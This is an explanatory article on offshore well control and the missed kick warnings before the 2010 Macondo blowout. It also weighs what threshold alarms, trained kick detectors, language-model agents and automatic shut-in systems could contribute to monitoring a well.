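# What offshore well-control failures teach about AI agents that monitor hazardous operations

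## How a well is kept under control, and what an AI monitoring agent would do

Well control means keeping oil, gas and water in the rock while people drill into it. On an offshore rig, somebody is always watching the pressures and the fluid coming back from the well, and somebody is always ready to close it. If the monitoring fails for long enough, fluid from the reservoir reaches the rig, where it can burn. The best-documented case is the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which blew out on 20 April 2010. Eleven people died, and the rig, the *Deepwater Horizon*, sank two days later.

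The crew that evening had working instruments, yet oil and gas flowed into the well for most of an hour before anyone recognised it. Software companies now sell programs that read the same kind of data. Some run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can explain a reading in words and suggest what to do about it. An AI monitoring agent (a system that watches live data, interprets it, and reports, advises or acts without being asked each time) might have saved the rig. But monitoring a well involves several tasks, and a system that is good at one may be useless at another.

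### Mud, cement and the blowout preventer

Oil and gas fill the pores of rock buried under thousands of feet of sediment, and the weight above puts them under pressure. In deepwater reservoirs that pressure can exceed 10,000 pounds per square inch (psi), hundreds of times the pressure at the surface, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). A hole drilled into the rock gives the oil and gas a path to escape, and drilling mud is the first barrier against that.

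Mud is a dense, expensive fluid that the crew pumps down the drill pipe. It flows out through the bit, picks up the broken rock and returns to the rig through the gap between the pipe and the wall of the hole, which drillers call the annulus. It also presses on the bottom of the well, and when it stands still that pressure depends only on its density and the depth. In oilfield units:

pressure (psi) = 0.052 × density (pounds per gallon) × vertical depth (feet)

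Seawater weighs about 8.6 pounds per gallon, but many deepwater reservoirs need mud heavier than 12 pounds per gallon to balance them. If the mud is too heavy, the rock cracks and the mud drains into it. The mud's pressure therefore has to stay between the pore pressure (the pressure of the fluid in the rock) and the fracture pressure (the pressure at which the rock cracks), and both change with depth. Eventually, mud heavy enough for the bottom of the hole would crack the rock further up. The crew then stops drilling, lowers steel pipe called casing into the hole, pumps cement around it, and continues with a narrower bit.

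Cement is a barrier too. In a well like Macondo, it should fill the annulus around the deepest casing and the bottom stretch of the casing itself, so that oil and gas cannot rise outside or inside the casing. Bad cement can go unnoticed while the mud alone holds the well, but it becomes dangerous when the crew removes the mud. At Macondo, the crew was to replace mud weighing about 14.2 pounds per gallon with seawater, which weighs about 8.6, down to 8,367 feet below sea level. That would lower the pressure at the bottom of the well by 0.052 × (14.2 − 8.6) × 8,367, or roughly 2,400 psi. Drillers call a well underbalanced when its fluid exerts less pressure than the reservoir does. Crews underbalance wells on purpose, and doing so is safe if the cement holds.

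The blowout preventer (BOP), a stack of valves on the wellhead at the seabed, comes last. The one at Macondo stood more than five storeys high and weighed over 300 tons. A wide steel pipe, the riser, joins the BOP to the rig, and everything that enters the well goes down through both. The BOP's annular preventer is a ring of hard rubber that closes around the drill pipe. Its pipe rams are pairs of steel blocks that grip the pipe from both sides and seal the space around it. Its blind shear ram cuts the pipe and seals the entire well, but can't cut the thick joints where lengths of pipe screw together.

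All of these stay open during normal work. Mud and cement hold the reservoir back without anyone acting, but the preventer does so only once it closes, which takes a ram 40 seconds to a minute. Two automatic triggers can close the blind shear ram. The "deadman" closes it if the power, communication and hydraulic lines from the rig fail, and the "autoshear" closes it if the rig drifts out of position. Neither responds to oil and gas coming up the well, so a preventer like Macondo's stays open unless someone closes it, however much gas flows through it, as long as its lines are intact and the rig is in position.

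A blowout preventer may not work if the crew closes it late. The National Academies report *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) concluded that the rig's blowout preventer was neither designed nor tested for the conditions that most likely existed when the crew tried to regain control.

### A kick, and what the crew does about it

A kick is an unwanted flow of oil, gas or water from the rock into the well, and it becomes a blowout if nobody stops it. Crews routinely handle kicks that they see early, but no instrument on the rig detects a kick directly. The driller, who runs the drilling controls and has first responsibility for watching the well, has to infer it from other signs. More fluid may come back than the pumps send down, or the level in the tanks that hold the mud (the pits) may rise when it should stay constant. The pressure in the drill pipe may change for no obvious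 reason, or the returning mud may carry more gas than before.

Gas makes delay dangerous because it expands as it rises and the pressure on it falls. The Chief Counsel's Report gives the example of 10 barrels at 5,000 feet that become more than 1,000 at the surface. Nearly all of that expansion happens near the surface. Gas volume varies roughly inversely with pressure, so in a column of seawater, leaving temperature aside, the 10 barrels would be only about 20 at 2,500 feet and still fewer than 100 at 500 feet. A kick that looks minor on a gauge can therefore turn violent with little further warning. The expanding gas also pushes mud out of the top of the riser, which lightens the column below and makes the reservoir flow faster.

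The crew's options depend on whether the gas has passed the preventer. If it is still below, the crew can close the well and keep it there. Once gas is above, closing the preventer only stops more from entering the riser, and the gas already there reaches the rig within minutes. The crew then has only the diverter, a seal beneath the rig floor that sends the flow either overboard or to the mud gas separator, a tank that can handle only small amounts. On the *Deepwater Horizon*, the flow went to the separator.

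A crew that suspects a kick starts with a flow check, stopping the pumps and watching whether the well still flows after the lines have drained. If it does, the driller shuts in the well, usually with an annular preventer or a pipe ram, and pumps down heavier "kill mud". The fluid that entered the well comes up under control through the choke line, a separate narrow pipe from the preventer to the rig. Once the pressure of the new mud exceeds that of the reservoir, the driller reopens the well and resumes work. If the kick has gone too far for this, the crew can use the blind shear ram.

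On 23 September 2025 the *Deepsea Bollsta*, a rig working for the Norwegian company Equinor in the North Sea's Troll field, was helping to plug an old well. The crew cut through a casing about 160 metres below the seabed, and water and gas came up onto the rig. The preventer closed within 71 seconds, as JPT's *Equinor Releases Findings on 'Red 1' Well Control Event at Troll Field* reported, and one person had minor injuries. But gas on the drill floor reached a flammable concentration before the diverter fully closed, according to Equinor's *Well Control Incident Troll Q-21* (2026). Equinor held that all safety barriers had worked as intended. Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, found that the crew had in practice made the cut with no working well barriers, after a badly calibrated instrument led people to misread the logs that should have revealed the gas. The disagreement is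 partly about wording, since the barriers that worked were mostly the ones that act after gas has escaped. But the two also disagree about what failed. Equinor said that the barriers isolating the reservoir stayed intact throughout, while Havtil traced the gas to a failure in the well's outer barrier.

### The Macondo well

Macondo lay 48 miles from shore under 4,992 feet of water. BP held the lease, designed the well and specified how to drill it, but did little of the physical work. Only seven of the 126 people on board were BP employees, including two well site leaders, the company's senior representatives on the rig. Transocean owned the *Deepwater Horizon*, a floating rig that used satellite positioning and thrusters to stay over the well, and supplied 79 of the people, including the drillers. Halliburton designed and pumped the cement. Its subsidiary Sperry Drilling provided two mudloggers,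 who monitored the well data as a second check but had no control over the rig. The operation cost BP about $1 million a day.

By 20 April the crew had finished drilling and was preparing for temporary abandonment, which means plugging the well and moving the rig away so that a production facility can extract the oil later. The cement at the bottom had not sealed off the reservoir, and people from BP and Transocean had misread the test that showed this. The crew then replaced mud with seawater before setting another cement plug. From then on, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) report *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), the only physical barrier left was the open blowout preventer, which depended mainly on people detecting the kick and closing it in time. The crew closed it after gas had passed, and the explosions that followed killed 11 people and seriously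 injured 17 others. In all, 115 people got off the rig, and about 4 million barrels of oil and gas escaped.

### Who investigated

President Obama set up the National Commission in May 2010, with the former senator Bob Graham and William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, as co-chairs. Its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, led the investigation into causes. He had no subpoena power, so he relied on the companies to cooperate, and they mostly did. His team's report is the main source for what the crew could see and when. That record exists largely because Sperry's system kept sending data ashore until the first explosion, while data held only on Transocean's system was lost when the rig sank.

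The National Academy of Engineering and the National Research Council ran a more technical study. The Coast Guard and the federal offshore regulator formed a Joint Investigation Team, so the regulator was investigating an accident that had happened under its own oversight. The CSB, an independent federal agency, started late, had to take Transocean to court for documents and witnesses, and published in 2016. BP and Transocean each investigated themselves, and the independent Deepwater Horizon Study Group wrote its own account.

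These inquiries did not all have the same evidence. According to the CSB, the threat of lawsuits limited what BP and Transocean released, and most of the earlier reports came out without the full results of tests on the preventer. These gaps matter a good deal for explaining why the preventer failed to seal the well, but less for the monitoring, on which the accounts agree closely. The National Academies reported that the flow went unnoticed for more than 50 minutes, and the CSB reported almost an hour.

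### Four kinds of machine that might watch a well

Jason Gahr of ExxonMobil told a drilling conference in March 2026 that AI is "not one thing" but a family of capabilities, each with its own risks and maturity, according to JPT's *From Denial to Acceptance* (2026). For monitoring a well, the useful way to sort them is by whether they sound an alarm, make a judgment, give an explanation or close a valve.

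A fixed-threshold alarm sounds when a reading, such as pit volume, crosses a high or low limit that someone has set. Both data systems on the *Deepwater Horizon* had such alarms, and users could change the limits or switch the alarms off. The rule is easy to check, but it doesn't account for what the rig is doing at the time. These alarms are still standard on rig displays in late 2026.

A trained kick detector replaces the limit with a statistical model. Engineers fit the model to records of past wells, including some with kicks, so that it picks out the combinations of flow, volume and pressure that tend to accompany a kick. On a live well, the model uses the readings to classify whether a kick is occurring or to estimate its probability. BP uses its kick-detection algorithms worldwide, according to JPT's *BP Optimizes 'On the Go' Using Automated Drilling Through MPD*. Beaubouef's *Well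 control technologies going electric, digital* lists early kick detection among the established technologies, but that category also includes equipment that only measures flow more precisely. Much of this monitoring now also takes place outside the driller's cabin. ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi state oil company, has put more than 120 rigs on a single AI-enabled monitoring platform, according to Offshore Engineer's *ADNOC, SLB Roll Out AI Platform Across More Than 120 Drilling Rigs*.

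A language-model agent works with words as well as numbers. It can look up a procedure, compare a reading with earlier wells, list likely causes and recommend a next step. *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (Lopes, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) shows how this differs from detection, though in wells already producing oil rather than in drilling. Its agent works downstream of trained software that detects and classifies faults, and uses a general-purpose model, Qwen 3.5, with no special training on oil wells. The agent received a written profile of each known fault and, in place of the raw sensor curves, summary figures for four pressure and temperature sensors (how far each had moved from its baseline, how fast, and whether it oscillated). It returned a ranked list of causes with reasons.

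On its own it was a weak classifier, ranking the right fault first in 35% of 191 cases and in the top three in 64%. It did especially badly with "flow instability", where its answers were spread across valve trouble, mineral scale and other faults that can all make a well unstable. Lopes and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the label, which names a symptom rather than a cause. A drilling crew faces the same difficulty when the pressure in the drill pipe jumps, since that is also a symptom with several possible causes.

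Lopes and colleagues also gave the agent a proposed fault and had it judge whether the sensor figures supported the proposal. Of the proposals it accepted, 91% were correct. This is a modest improvement on the 80% that a program accepting everything would have scored, since 149 of the 187 proposals were correct. The agent also rejected a third of the correct proposals. The wrong proposals were picked at random from the other faults. They regard this as a conservative test, but it looks more like a generous one, because a real classifier tends to confuse faults that resemble each other. The agent did better with unfamiliar faults. When the researchers left fault types out of its profiles, it flagged 548 of 611 cases as new.

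As of late 2026, drilling companies use language-model agents as advisers. *Generative and agentic AI solutions unlock new insights for drilling* (Whitfield, 2026) describes products from SLB, Kwantis and DeepIQ that search well records, interpret data and suggest next steps to engineers. SLB's Maged Eltom told Whitfield that "the human still has to be there". None of the article's examples is assigned to watch for kicks. BP has a chat assistant that offshore staff use to find standards and past incidents. According to *PetroBench* (2026), language models in petroleum engineering mostly support knowledge and analysis, and engineers still make the critical decisions.

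An automatic shut-in system closes the valve. When readings leave a set range, Safe Influx's design follows a fixed sequence: it moves the drill pipe so that no thick joint sits in the path of the rams, stops the motor that turns the pipe, stops the mud pumps and closes the preventer. Offshore Engineer's *Automated Well Control System Tested* (2019) reported a first field trial on a land rig in Aberdeen. The magazine's *Safe Influx, Weatherford Integrated Well Tech Completes Rig Trial Successfully* reported a later trial that added Weatherford's equipment for drilling under controlled pressure. SPE's webinar *Automated Well Control Value Proposition* (2024) was still making the commercial case for such systems, with a claim of up to 50% lower risk costs per well, and no operator appears to have reported routine offshore use since. Yang (2024), in *Development and Application of Intelligent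 Control Devices for BOPs*, notes that the preventer controls in wide use have little automation and need people in several positions to act together.

How intelligent a system is doesn't determine how much control it has over a well. An automatic shut-in system can run on a simple threshold with no AI, while a language-model agent that discusses a pressure reading fluently may not be connected to any valve. Names like "agent" and "autonomous" don't make clear how intelligent a system is or what it controls. Whiteside (2026), in *Transforming trusted data into better operational decisions is key to realizing value*, reports on the "agents" of the software company Exebenus, which are trained models that each look for one drilling problem. Exebenus ran three of them on the records of a well where the pipe had got stuck, and one detected the problem about six hours before the crew did. The company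 ran this test itself on a well already known to have gone wrong, so the result doesn't show how often the same model would raise an alarm on a healthy well. ADNOC's "autonomous well control", which Beaubouef describes, adjusts producing wells and does not handle kicks.

### The steps of the job

The National Commission's chief counsel concluded that closing the preventer at Macondo before gas entered the riser should have stopped the flow. The National Academies found that the first explosions and the deaths would probably still have happened even if the emergency systems had fired the blind shear ram and it had worked. A monitor's value therefore lies in the minutes before gas passes the preventer.

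In those minutes, instruments measure flow and pressure, and somebody notices that a reading is off, works out why, and tells whoever can act on it. That person decides whether to close the well, and others supervise the work. The instruments at Macondo seem to have worked, since the chief counsel's team found no evidence that the sensors or displays malfunctioned that day. But the crew missed some warning signs, and saw others without recognising a kick. Data reached offices on shore, where nobody had a duty to review it before work continued. Near the end, people on the rig discussed strange pressures for about ten minutes before anyone closed a valve. A louder alarm might have helped with the signs that nobody saw, but it's much less clear how it would have helped with signs that experienced people had already seen and explained away.

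## The warning signs missed in the last two hours at Macondo

At 8:02 p.m. on 20 April 2010 the crew began pumping seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud out of the riser, and the first explosion came at 9:49. The well became underbalanced and oil and gas started to come in at 8:52, according to the flow model in BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010), or at 8:50, according to Transocean's analysis. The two-minute difference matters little, because the chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found no sign of a kick on the instruments before about 9:00.

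Three people were directly responsible for watching the well. Dewey Revette, the driller, sat in the drill shack, the control cabin overlooking the rig floor. Stephen Curtis, an assistant driller, was probably in the chair beside him. Joseph Keith, the mudlogger, was one flight of stairs away with 12 screens. Jason Anderson, the toolpusher, supervised the drillers for Transocean, and Don Vidrine was BP's well site leader on duty. Revette, Curtis and Anderson died that night, so what they thought is known only from the data, some phone calls and the few survivors who passed through the drill shack.

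The most useful reading was the drill pipe pressure. The pipe and the annulus around it connect at the bottom of the pipe. When the fluid in the annulus is heavier than the fluid in the pipe, it pushes back up the pipe, and the gauge at the top shows the difference. As seawater pushes the heavy fluid out of the riser, that difference shrinks and the pressure should fall. It did fall for about an hour, and a mud engineer who looked at the screen at 8:10 correctly "thought everything was fine".

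The times and sizes below come from the chief counsel's team, who worked from Sperry's log.

| Time (p.m.) | Sign | Who could see it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:01 | Drill pipe pressure stops falling and starts to rise | Driller, assistant driller; mudlogger on a break | Carried on pumping |
| 9:08 | Pressure up about 100 psi, pumps steady | The same two, and the mudlogger on his return | Mudlogger reviewed the log and saw nothing wrong |
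| 9:08 | Flow continues about a minute longer than usual after the pumps stop | All three | Mudlogger looked at a camera and saw no flow |
| 9:08–9:14 | Pressure up about 250 psi, pumps off | All three | Restarted the pumps |
| 9:27 | Kill line at about 800 psi, drill pipe at about 2,500 | Driller and toolpusher | Stopped the pumps at 9:30 to investigate |
| 9:30–9:35 | Drill pipe pressure up about 550 psi, pumps off | Driller and toolpusher | Tried to bleed the pressure off |
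| 9:38 | Pressure jumps back by about 600 psi | Driller and toolpusher | Went on looking for a cause |
| 9:40–9:43 | Mud overflows onto the rig floor | Everyone nearby | Closed the annular preventer at 9:41 |
| 9:49 | First explosion | | |

### Signs that nobody noticed

Between 9:01 and 9:08 the drill pipe pressure rose from 1,250 to 1,350 psi, by BP's figures, while the pumps ran at a constant rate. It had been falling for at least 40 minutes. The likely cause of the rise was heavy mud that the crew had left in the well below the end of the drill pipe, which oil and gas entering underneath were now pushing up around the pipe. A rise of 100 psi would have looked slight on a screen showing only trend lines, but it would have been much more noticeable on the numerical displays.

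Keith missed the start of it. Shortly before 9:00 he phoned Curtis to say he was stepping out, then went downstairs to use the restroom, get a coffee and smoke. The chief counsel's team put the break at about ten minutes. Keith testified to five to eight, according to BOEMRE's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), the offshore regulator's part of the joint federal investigation. Hopkins (2011), in *The Failure of Monitoring Prior to Blowout*, a working paper for the CSB, gives 15. The length of the break probably matters less than the fact that Keith, who had 18 years' experience, went back over the log for the time he had missed and, as he later put it, "didn't see nothing wrong". Revette and Curtis had the same pressure reading available throughout.

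At 9:08 the crew stopped the pumps. The spacer, a thick fluid that keeps the mud and seawater apart, had reached the rig, and the crew had to test a sample for oil before sending the rest into the sea. With the pumps off, they could also check whether the well was flowing on its own. The time flow takes to die away after pumping stops differs from rig to rig, and this time it took about a minute longer than usual for the *Deepwater Horizon*.

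Keith looked at the video feed from the return line, saw no flow and probably told the rig floor. Vidrine was there and thought that everything looked fine. The chief counsel's team offered several explanations for how Keith could have missed the flow. He may have seen some and taken it for the lines draining, or he may not have watched long enough to tell. The flow may have been too small to show on video. Or the crew may already have sent it overboard, bypassing the camera. Someone could have checked directly by walking to the return line and looking behind a tank upstream of the fork. Crews on this rig commonly did that, but apparently nobody did so then. Keith's check was probably worse than no check at all, because the others now believed someone had confirmed that the well wasn't flowing.

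During the same pause, the drill pipe pressure climbed from 1,017 to 1,263 psi in five and a half minutes, according to BP. In a sealed well with the pumps off, it should have stayed flat. Based on its modelling, BP attributed the rise to mud moving up around the pipe as the reservoir fed about nine barrels a minute into the well. By the formula in the previous section, replacing about 850 feet of seawater with mud would add 246 psi, ignoring changes higher in the well.

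The chief counsel's team suggested that Revette may have missed the warning sign because he saw a minute of constant pressure and then turned to lining up another pump. The team found no reason why Curtis and Keith missed it too. Vidrine ordered the displacement to resume once the spacer had passed its test, and went back to his office to do paperwork.

Pressure that kept rising with the pumps off would have been the easiest of the unnoticed signs for a machine to catch. The crew's transfers between tanks confused the flow and volume readings, but they did not explain this rise. A program with one rule, and no trained model or language processing, could have sounded an alarm before the crew restarted the pumps at 9:14. But 20 minutes later the crew saw the same thing themselves, and it did not make them suspect a kick.

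Other work then took people away from the screens. Keith phoned Curtis to ask why the pumps were coming on gradually, and Curtis replied, "That's the way we're going to do it this time." At 9:17 the crew started a pump against a closed valve on the kill line, which, like the choke line, is a narrow pipe from the blowout preventer to the rig. Pressure spiked to 6,000 psi and the pump's relief valve blew. Revette sent a group that included Donald Clark, the other assistant driller on duty, to repair it. They had only just finished when the rig exploded. At about 9:20 Randy Ezell, the senior toolpusher, had phoned to ask how the displacement was going. "It's going fine," Anderson told him. "I've got this."

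The chief counsel's team saw no clear anomaly in the data between 9:14 and 9:27. BP's chronology shows drill pipe pressure rising over this period, then dropping 400 psi in about four minutes at a constant pump rate. In BP's model, the total oil and gas that had entered the well grew from about 39 barrels at 9:08 to about 300 at 9:31, a period that includes the stretch when the surviving log gave the least warning.

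### Signs the crew saw and misread

After the relief valve blew, someone opened the closed valve, and the kill line's gauge began to show the pressure in the well. By 9:27 the gauge read about 800 psi, compared with 2,500 psi on the drill pipe. The crew noticed the mismatch and shut down the pumps at 9:30 according to the chief counsel, or 9:31 according to BP.

David Young, the chief mate, came to the drill shack to ask when the next cement job would start. Revette and Anderson were there, looking at the screens from time to time. Revette said that they were "seeing a differential", and Young remembered both men as concerned but calm. Over the next five minutes the drill pipe pressure rose by another 550 psi with the pumps off.

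At 9:36 Revette had a floorhand, Caleb Holloway, open a valve to bleed off the pressure. This took longer than usual, and Revette told him to close the valve again. By 9:38 the pressure had shot back up by about 600 psi. If the pressure had only been trapped in the closed pipe, it would have stayed down after draining, so its return within a couple of minutes meant that something was feeding it. The crew doesn't seem to have recognized that the bleed-off had tested this.

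The two men were not novices, and Ezell testified that Anderson had more experience of shutting in wells for kicks than anyone else on the rig. The kick was hard to recognize partly because it first raised the drill pipe pressure. A kick more often lowers it, because light oil and gas replace heavier fluid around the pipe, but at Macondo the heavy mud arrived first. BP's model reproduces this sequence fairly well, with the pressure rising until about 9:35 as mud passed the end of the pipe and then falling as oil and gas followed. The crew also had reason not to suspect a kick. They had just accepted a negative pressure test as proof that the well was sealed, after explaining away a pressure reading that should have made them fail the test.

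As far as the chief counsel's team could tell, the crew never made a flow check. The pumps were already off, so they only had to look. BP estimated that the well was then flowing at 60 to 70 barrels (more than 2,500 gallons) a minute. The return-line camera and Keith's flow meter couldn't detect this because the flow was going overboard. The driller's own flow meter was further upstream and should have registered it, but its data was lost when the rig sank, so nobody can now say whether the meter was working or whether anyone looked at it.

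Anderson told Young that he wasn't sure whether they would need to circulate, and that the meeting about the cement job was probably a couple of hours off. Then he left for the pump room. Young ran into Holloway on the way out, and they talked and joked for a couple of minutes. Curtis also stopped to chat with Holloway on his way back to the drill shack. Nobody phoned Keith, Ezell or Vidrine about the pressures.

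### Recognition after gas had passed the preventer

In BP's model, oil and gas passed the open preventer and entered the riser at about 9:38. Over the next four minutes, the drill pipe pressure fell from 1,400 to 338 psi. Drillers associate such a drop with a kick, but by then closing the preventer was no longer enough, because oil and gas were already above it.

Mud spilled onto the rig floor at about 9:40 and then shot up through the derrick. Anderson was back by then, and at 9:41 he closed the annular preventer. The crew had taken nearly 50 minutes to recognise the problem, then acted within a minute or two.

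BP estimated that about 1,000 barrels had entered the well when Anderson acted, and about 2,000 by the time of the explosion. The annular preventer did not seal at first. Drill pipe pressure levelled off at 1,200 psi, whereas the chief counsel's team would have expected about 6,000 psi in a closed well. At 9:47 the pressure climbed steeply, probably because the crew had closed a pipe ram or tightened the annular preventer. The well may then have been shut in, but enough gas was already above the preventer to destroy the rig.

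Curtis phoned Ezell to say that the well had blown out. According to the findings BOEMRE published, Keith told investigators that he learned of it when it "sounded like it was raining outside" and he smelled gas. Transocean's most senior manager on board was in the shower at the time.

### How clear were the signs?

The chief counsel's team concluded that the data "showed clear indications of a kick", and that even at 9:30 the crew had "plenty of time" to close the preventer. BOEMRE's expert, the petroleum engineer John Smith, said the crew should have stopped for a flow check at 8:58, when flow out of the well jumped and the pits began a gain of about 100 barrels over 15 minutes. He called the flow after the pumps stopped at 9:09 "a conclusive indicator" that a kick was in progress.

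Transocean's internal investigator described the later pressures as "a confusing signal" that took months of work to explain. Hopkins agreed that the data were ambiguous. He argued that other work on the rig masked any evidence for at least the first 14 minutes after the well began to flow. In his view, the extra flow at 9:08 was perhaps the clearest sign, but it was inconclusive and brief enough to miss easily. He thought the drillers' conduct after 9:30 was "not unreasonable", since a strange pressure does not necessarily mean a kick and people have to investigate before taking drastic action. Hopkins also cited a Sperry analyst who examined the data for the joint investigation. The analyst testified that the data did not unequivocally show a flowing well, and that he couldn't be sure he would have acted differently from Keith.

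Most of these people had something at stake. Transocean employed the drillers and Sperry employed the mudlogger, so both companies had a motive to find the data confusing, while BP had a motive to find them clear. Hopkins had no such stake. In his paper, he also blames BP and Transocean for letting the rush to finish the well make Keith's job almost impossible.

On the flow and volume readings, Hopkins has the better case. At 8:58 the crew was about to empty a small tank into the return line, which added to the flow and to the volume in the pits. BP's investigators corrected for this and calculated a gain of 39 barrels over ten minutes, but they accepted that the emptying could have hidden the kick. BOEMRE's report treats odd readings from 8:38 onwards as signals of a kick. By both BP's and Transocean's estimates, though, the well wasn't flowing until 8:50 or later, and the chief counsel's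 team traced the low flow-out at 8:38 to fluid the crew had sent around the meter. It is hard to blame Keith for mistaking a kick for routine pumping when a specialist with the whole log and plenty of time can make the opposite mistake.

Hopkins points out that a kick can raise or lower the pressure, and so can other things. That makes it hard to identify the cause of a change, but not to notice a change when the pumps are off and the pressure should be steady. His paper does not discuss the rise of about 250 psi between 9:08 and 9:14, which is the strongest evidence against his view, or explain why the crew did no flow check after 9:30. He defends the crew for investigating before closing the well. Whether they should have closed it first is open to dispute, but a flow check was the quickest way they had to investigate.

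"Plenty of time" is still generous. The chief counsel's team counted the 10 to 13 minutes between the pumps stopping and mud reaching the rig floor, by which point it was too late. In BP's model, gas entered the riser at 9:38, seven or eight minutes after the pumps stopped. An annular preventer takes about 45 seconds to close, so a crew could have closed it in time by going straight to look at the return line, but not after spending five minutes discussing the pressure and two more bleeding it off.

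Anyone who replays the Macondo log through a kick detector today knows, as the investigators did, that the well blew out, and lacks the readings from the driller's own flow meter.

### The kick of 8 March

Six weeks earlier, several of the same people, Revette, Curtis, Clark and Keith, had caught a kick in the same well. On 8 March the rig was drilling at about 13,300 feet when oil or gas began to flow in. BP estimated that they took 33 minutes to recognise it and put the influx at 35 to 40 barrels. A sensor near the drill bit had registered a drop in pressure within two minutes of the bit entering the sand that caused the kick.

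The crew eventually responded correctly. They saw rising flow-out, a slow gain in the pits, more gas in the mud and lower pressure downhole, so they stopped the pumps, checked for flow and shut in the well. But the drill pipe had stuck, and BP had to cut it and drill around the lost section. According to BOEMRE, Transocean's people admitted to John Guide, BP's wells team leader, that they had "screwed up" by not catching the kick sooner.

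Even if the crew had taken 33 minutes to respond, as in the March kick, they would probably have saved the rig on 20 April. The gain by 9:08 was 39 barrels, about the size of the whole March kick. A delay of that length starting at 8:52 would have ended at 9:25, about 13 minutes before gas reached the riser.

In March several indicators moved together, but on 20 April the way the crew moved fluid around the rig had made most of them less reliable. The March crew was also drilling, which is when people expect kicks. The chief counsel's team cited a 2001 study of 48 deepwater kicks in the Gulf of Mexico, only one of which occurred while a crew was abandoning a well.

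BP made some effort to learn from the March event. Guide told the well site leaders to "up their game" and spoke to the Transocean and Sperry crews. One of BP's geologists wrote that staff should "be prepared to have some false alarms and not be afraid of it". But BOEMRE found that BP never carried out the formal investigation its own rules required, and that the study it did carry out covered the pressures in the rock, not how the crew watched the well. Transocean's report on the event listed no findings, according to BP. Guide conceded to the chief counsel's team that the extra attention had apparently lasted only until the negative pressure test. The crew finished that test at 7:55 p.m. on 20 April, about an hour before the well began to flow.

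## Why the readings meant nothing without knowing what else the rig was doing

On 20 April the readings that had revealed the March kick changed several times for reasons unrelated to the reservoir. The crew was emptying tanks, switching pits and swinging cranes while it pumped, and most of this work affected the readings on the screens. Anyone watching had to know which job had caused which change to make much sense of the readings.

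### Four indicators and what else moves them

Pit gain is the most reliable indicator when the crew can use it, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling judged in its final report (2011). In the simplest set-up, the pumps draw mud from one pit and the well returns it to the same pit, so a rise in the level means something else has entered the well. Most jobs involve several fluids that must not mix, so the driller selects a group of pits and the computer adds their volumes into one figure, the active pit volume. This still works if all the fluid pumped down comes from those pits and all the fluid that comes up returns to them. During a displacement at sea, however, the pumps may take water from the ocean while the well returns mud, and the pits then fill up whether or not the well is flowing.

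Comparing rates avoids that trouble, since fluid should leave the well as fast as the pumps push it in, wherever it came from. People trust the figure for flow in, which is calculated by multiplying pump speed by the volume of each stroke, but flow out is measured, so its accuracy depends on the sensor. With the pumps off, both should be zero once the lines have drained, but a little flow out can have a harmless cause. Mud expands as it warms, the rig heaves on the swell, and rock that took in mud under pump pressure sometimes releases it, an effect drillers call ballooning.

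Many things change drill pipe pressure. A kick can push it up or down, as happened at Macondo, but a hole in the pipe also lowers it, a clog or the wrong fluid raises it, and worn pump valves change it too. For this reason, the commission called it more ambiguous than volume or flow. Even when the cause isn't a kick, it can be a reason to stop, as with a hole in the pipe or a worn pump. The chief counsel's team thought any unexplained change should make the driller check the well.

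Sensors on the return line also measure the gas in the mud. The reading rises when the bit enters rock that contains oil or gas, and when the pressure in the rock is rising, but also when the crew starts circulating again after a pause. At 8:16 p.m. on 20 April it rose for that last reason and then tapered off. Gas readings are also a poor guide to a kick like the one at Macondo, because by the time the gas reaches a sensor at the surface, it has passed the blowout preventer.

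### Counting the barrels

The crew could still have used the pits during the displacement, but somebody had to do a sum:

gain = returns measured − (pump strokes × volume per stroke) − transfers from other tanks

"Returns measured" is the increase in volume in the pits receiving the mud. The second term is the seawater pumped down the well, which should have pushed out an equal volume. The third subtracts mud that came from elsewhere on the rig. Whatever remains came out of the rock.

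BP estimated the gain between 8:58 and 9:08 at about 39 barrels. The other figures here are illustrative. Suppose the pumps made 1,600 strokes of 0.125 barrels each, which is 200 barrels of seawater, and the crew drained 60 barrels into the return line from a trip tank, a small tank used mainly to top up the well while the crew pulls pipe out. The pits would then rise by 299 barrels, and subtracting the seawater and the trip tank fluid gives the gain, 299 − 200 − 60 = 39 barrels.

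Without the last term, the calculated gain is 99 barrels. The same omission would show a gain of 60 barrels on a well with no kick, a false alarm large enough to frighten anybody. Emptying a trip tank can therefore look like a kick. It can also hide one, because a mudlogger who knows that the tank is emptying, but not how much was in it, can attribute all 99 barrels to the tank.

Filling the tank has the opposite effect. If the crew sends 60 barrels of the returns into the trip tank, the pits rise by only 179, and someone who compares that with the 200 pumped will think the well is losing 21 barrels. The reservoir has actually added 39 barrels, but the comparison leaves out the 60 in the trip tank.

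The flow meters did not help with this. Hopkins dated the second emptying of the trip tank from 8:59 to 9:06. At that speed, 60 barrels would add nearly 9 barrels a minute to the return line, while the reservoir was adding about 4. The chief counsel's team found that the crew also slowed all three pumps at 8:59, so flow-out should have dropped, but it rose. Anyone monitoring the well had to expect the drop, notice the rise, know the tank was being emptied, and ask whether that explained the whole increase. The timing is also uncertain. BP's investigators put the slowing of the pumps at about 8:50, though they and the chief counsel's team both used Sperry's data.

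### Six jobs that spoiled the data

The chief counsel's team listed six things the crew was doing during the displacement that could have interfered with the readings.

The crew first pumped seawater straight from the sea chest, the rig's water intake. This opened the loop, so the pit level climbed steadily and nobody could spot a kick by glancing at it. They needed to do the calculation above, which was their regular practice, but no evidence shows whether anyone did it that night. The crew could instead have run the seawater through the active pits on its way to the pumps, which would have kept the level flat on a healthy well.

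The crew also emptied the trip tanks from 8:28 to 8:34 and again from 8:59. The effect on the readings was harder to avoid here, because the rig's plumbing apparently forced the fluid past the flow meters and into the same pits as the returns, which inflated the flow and pit readings at once.

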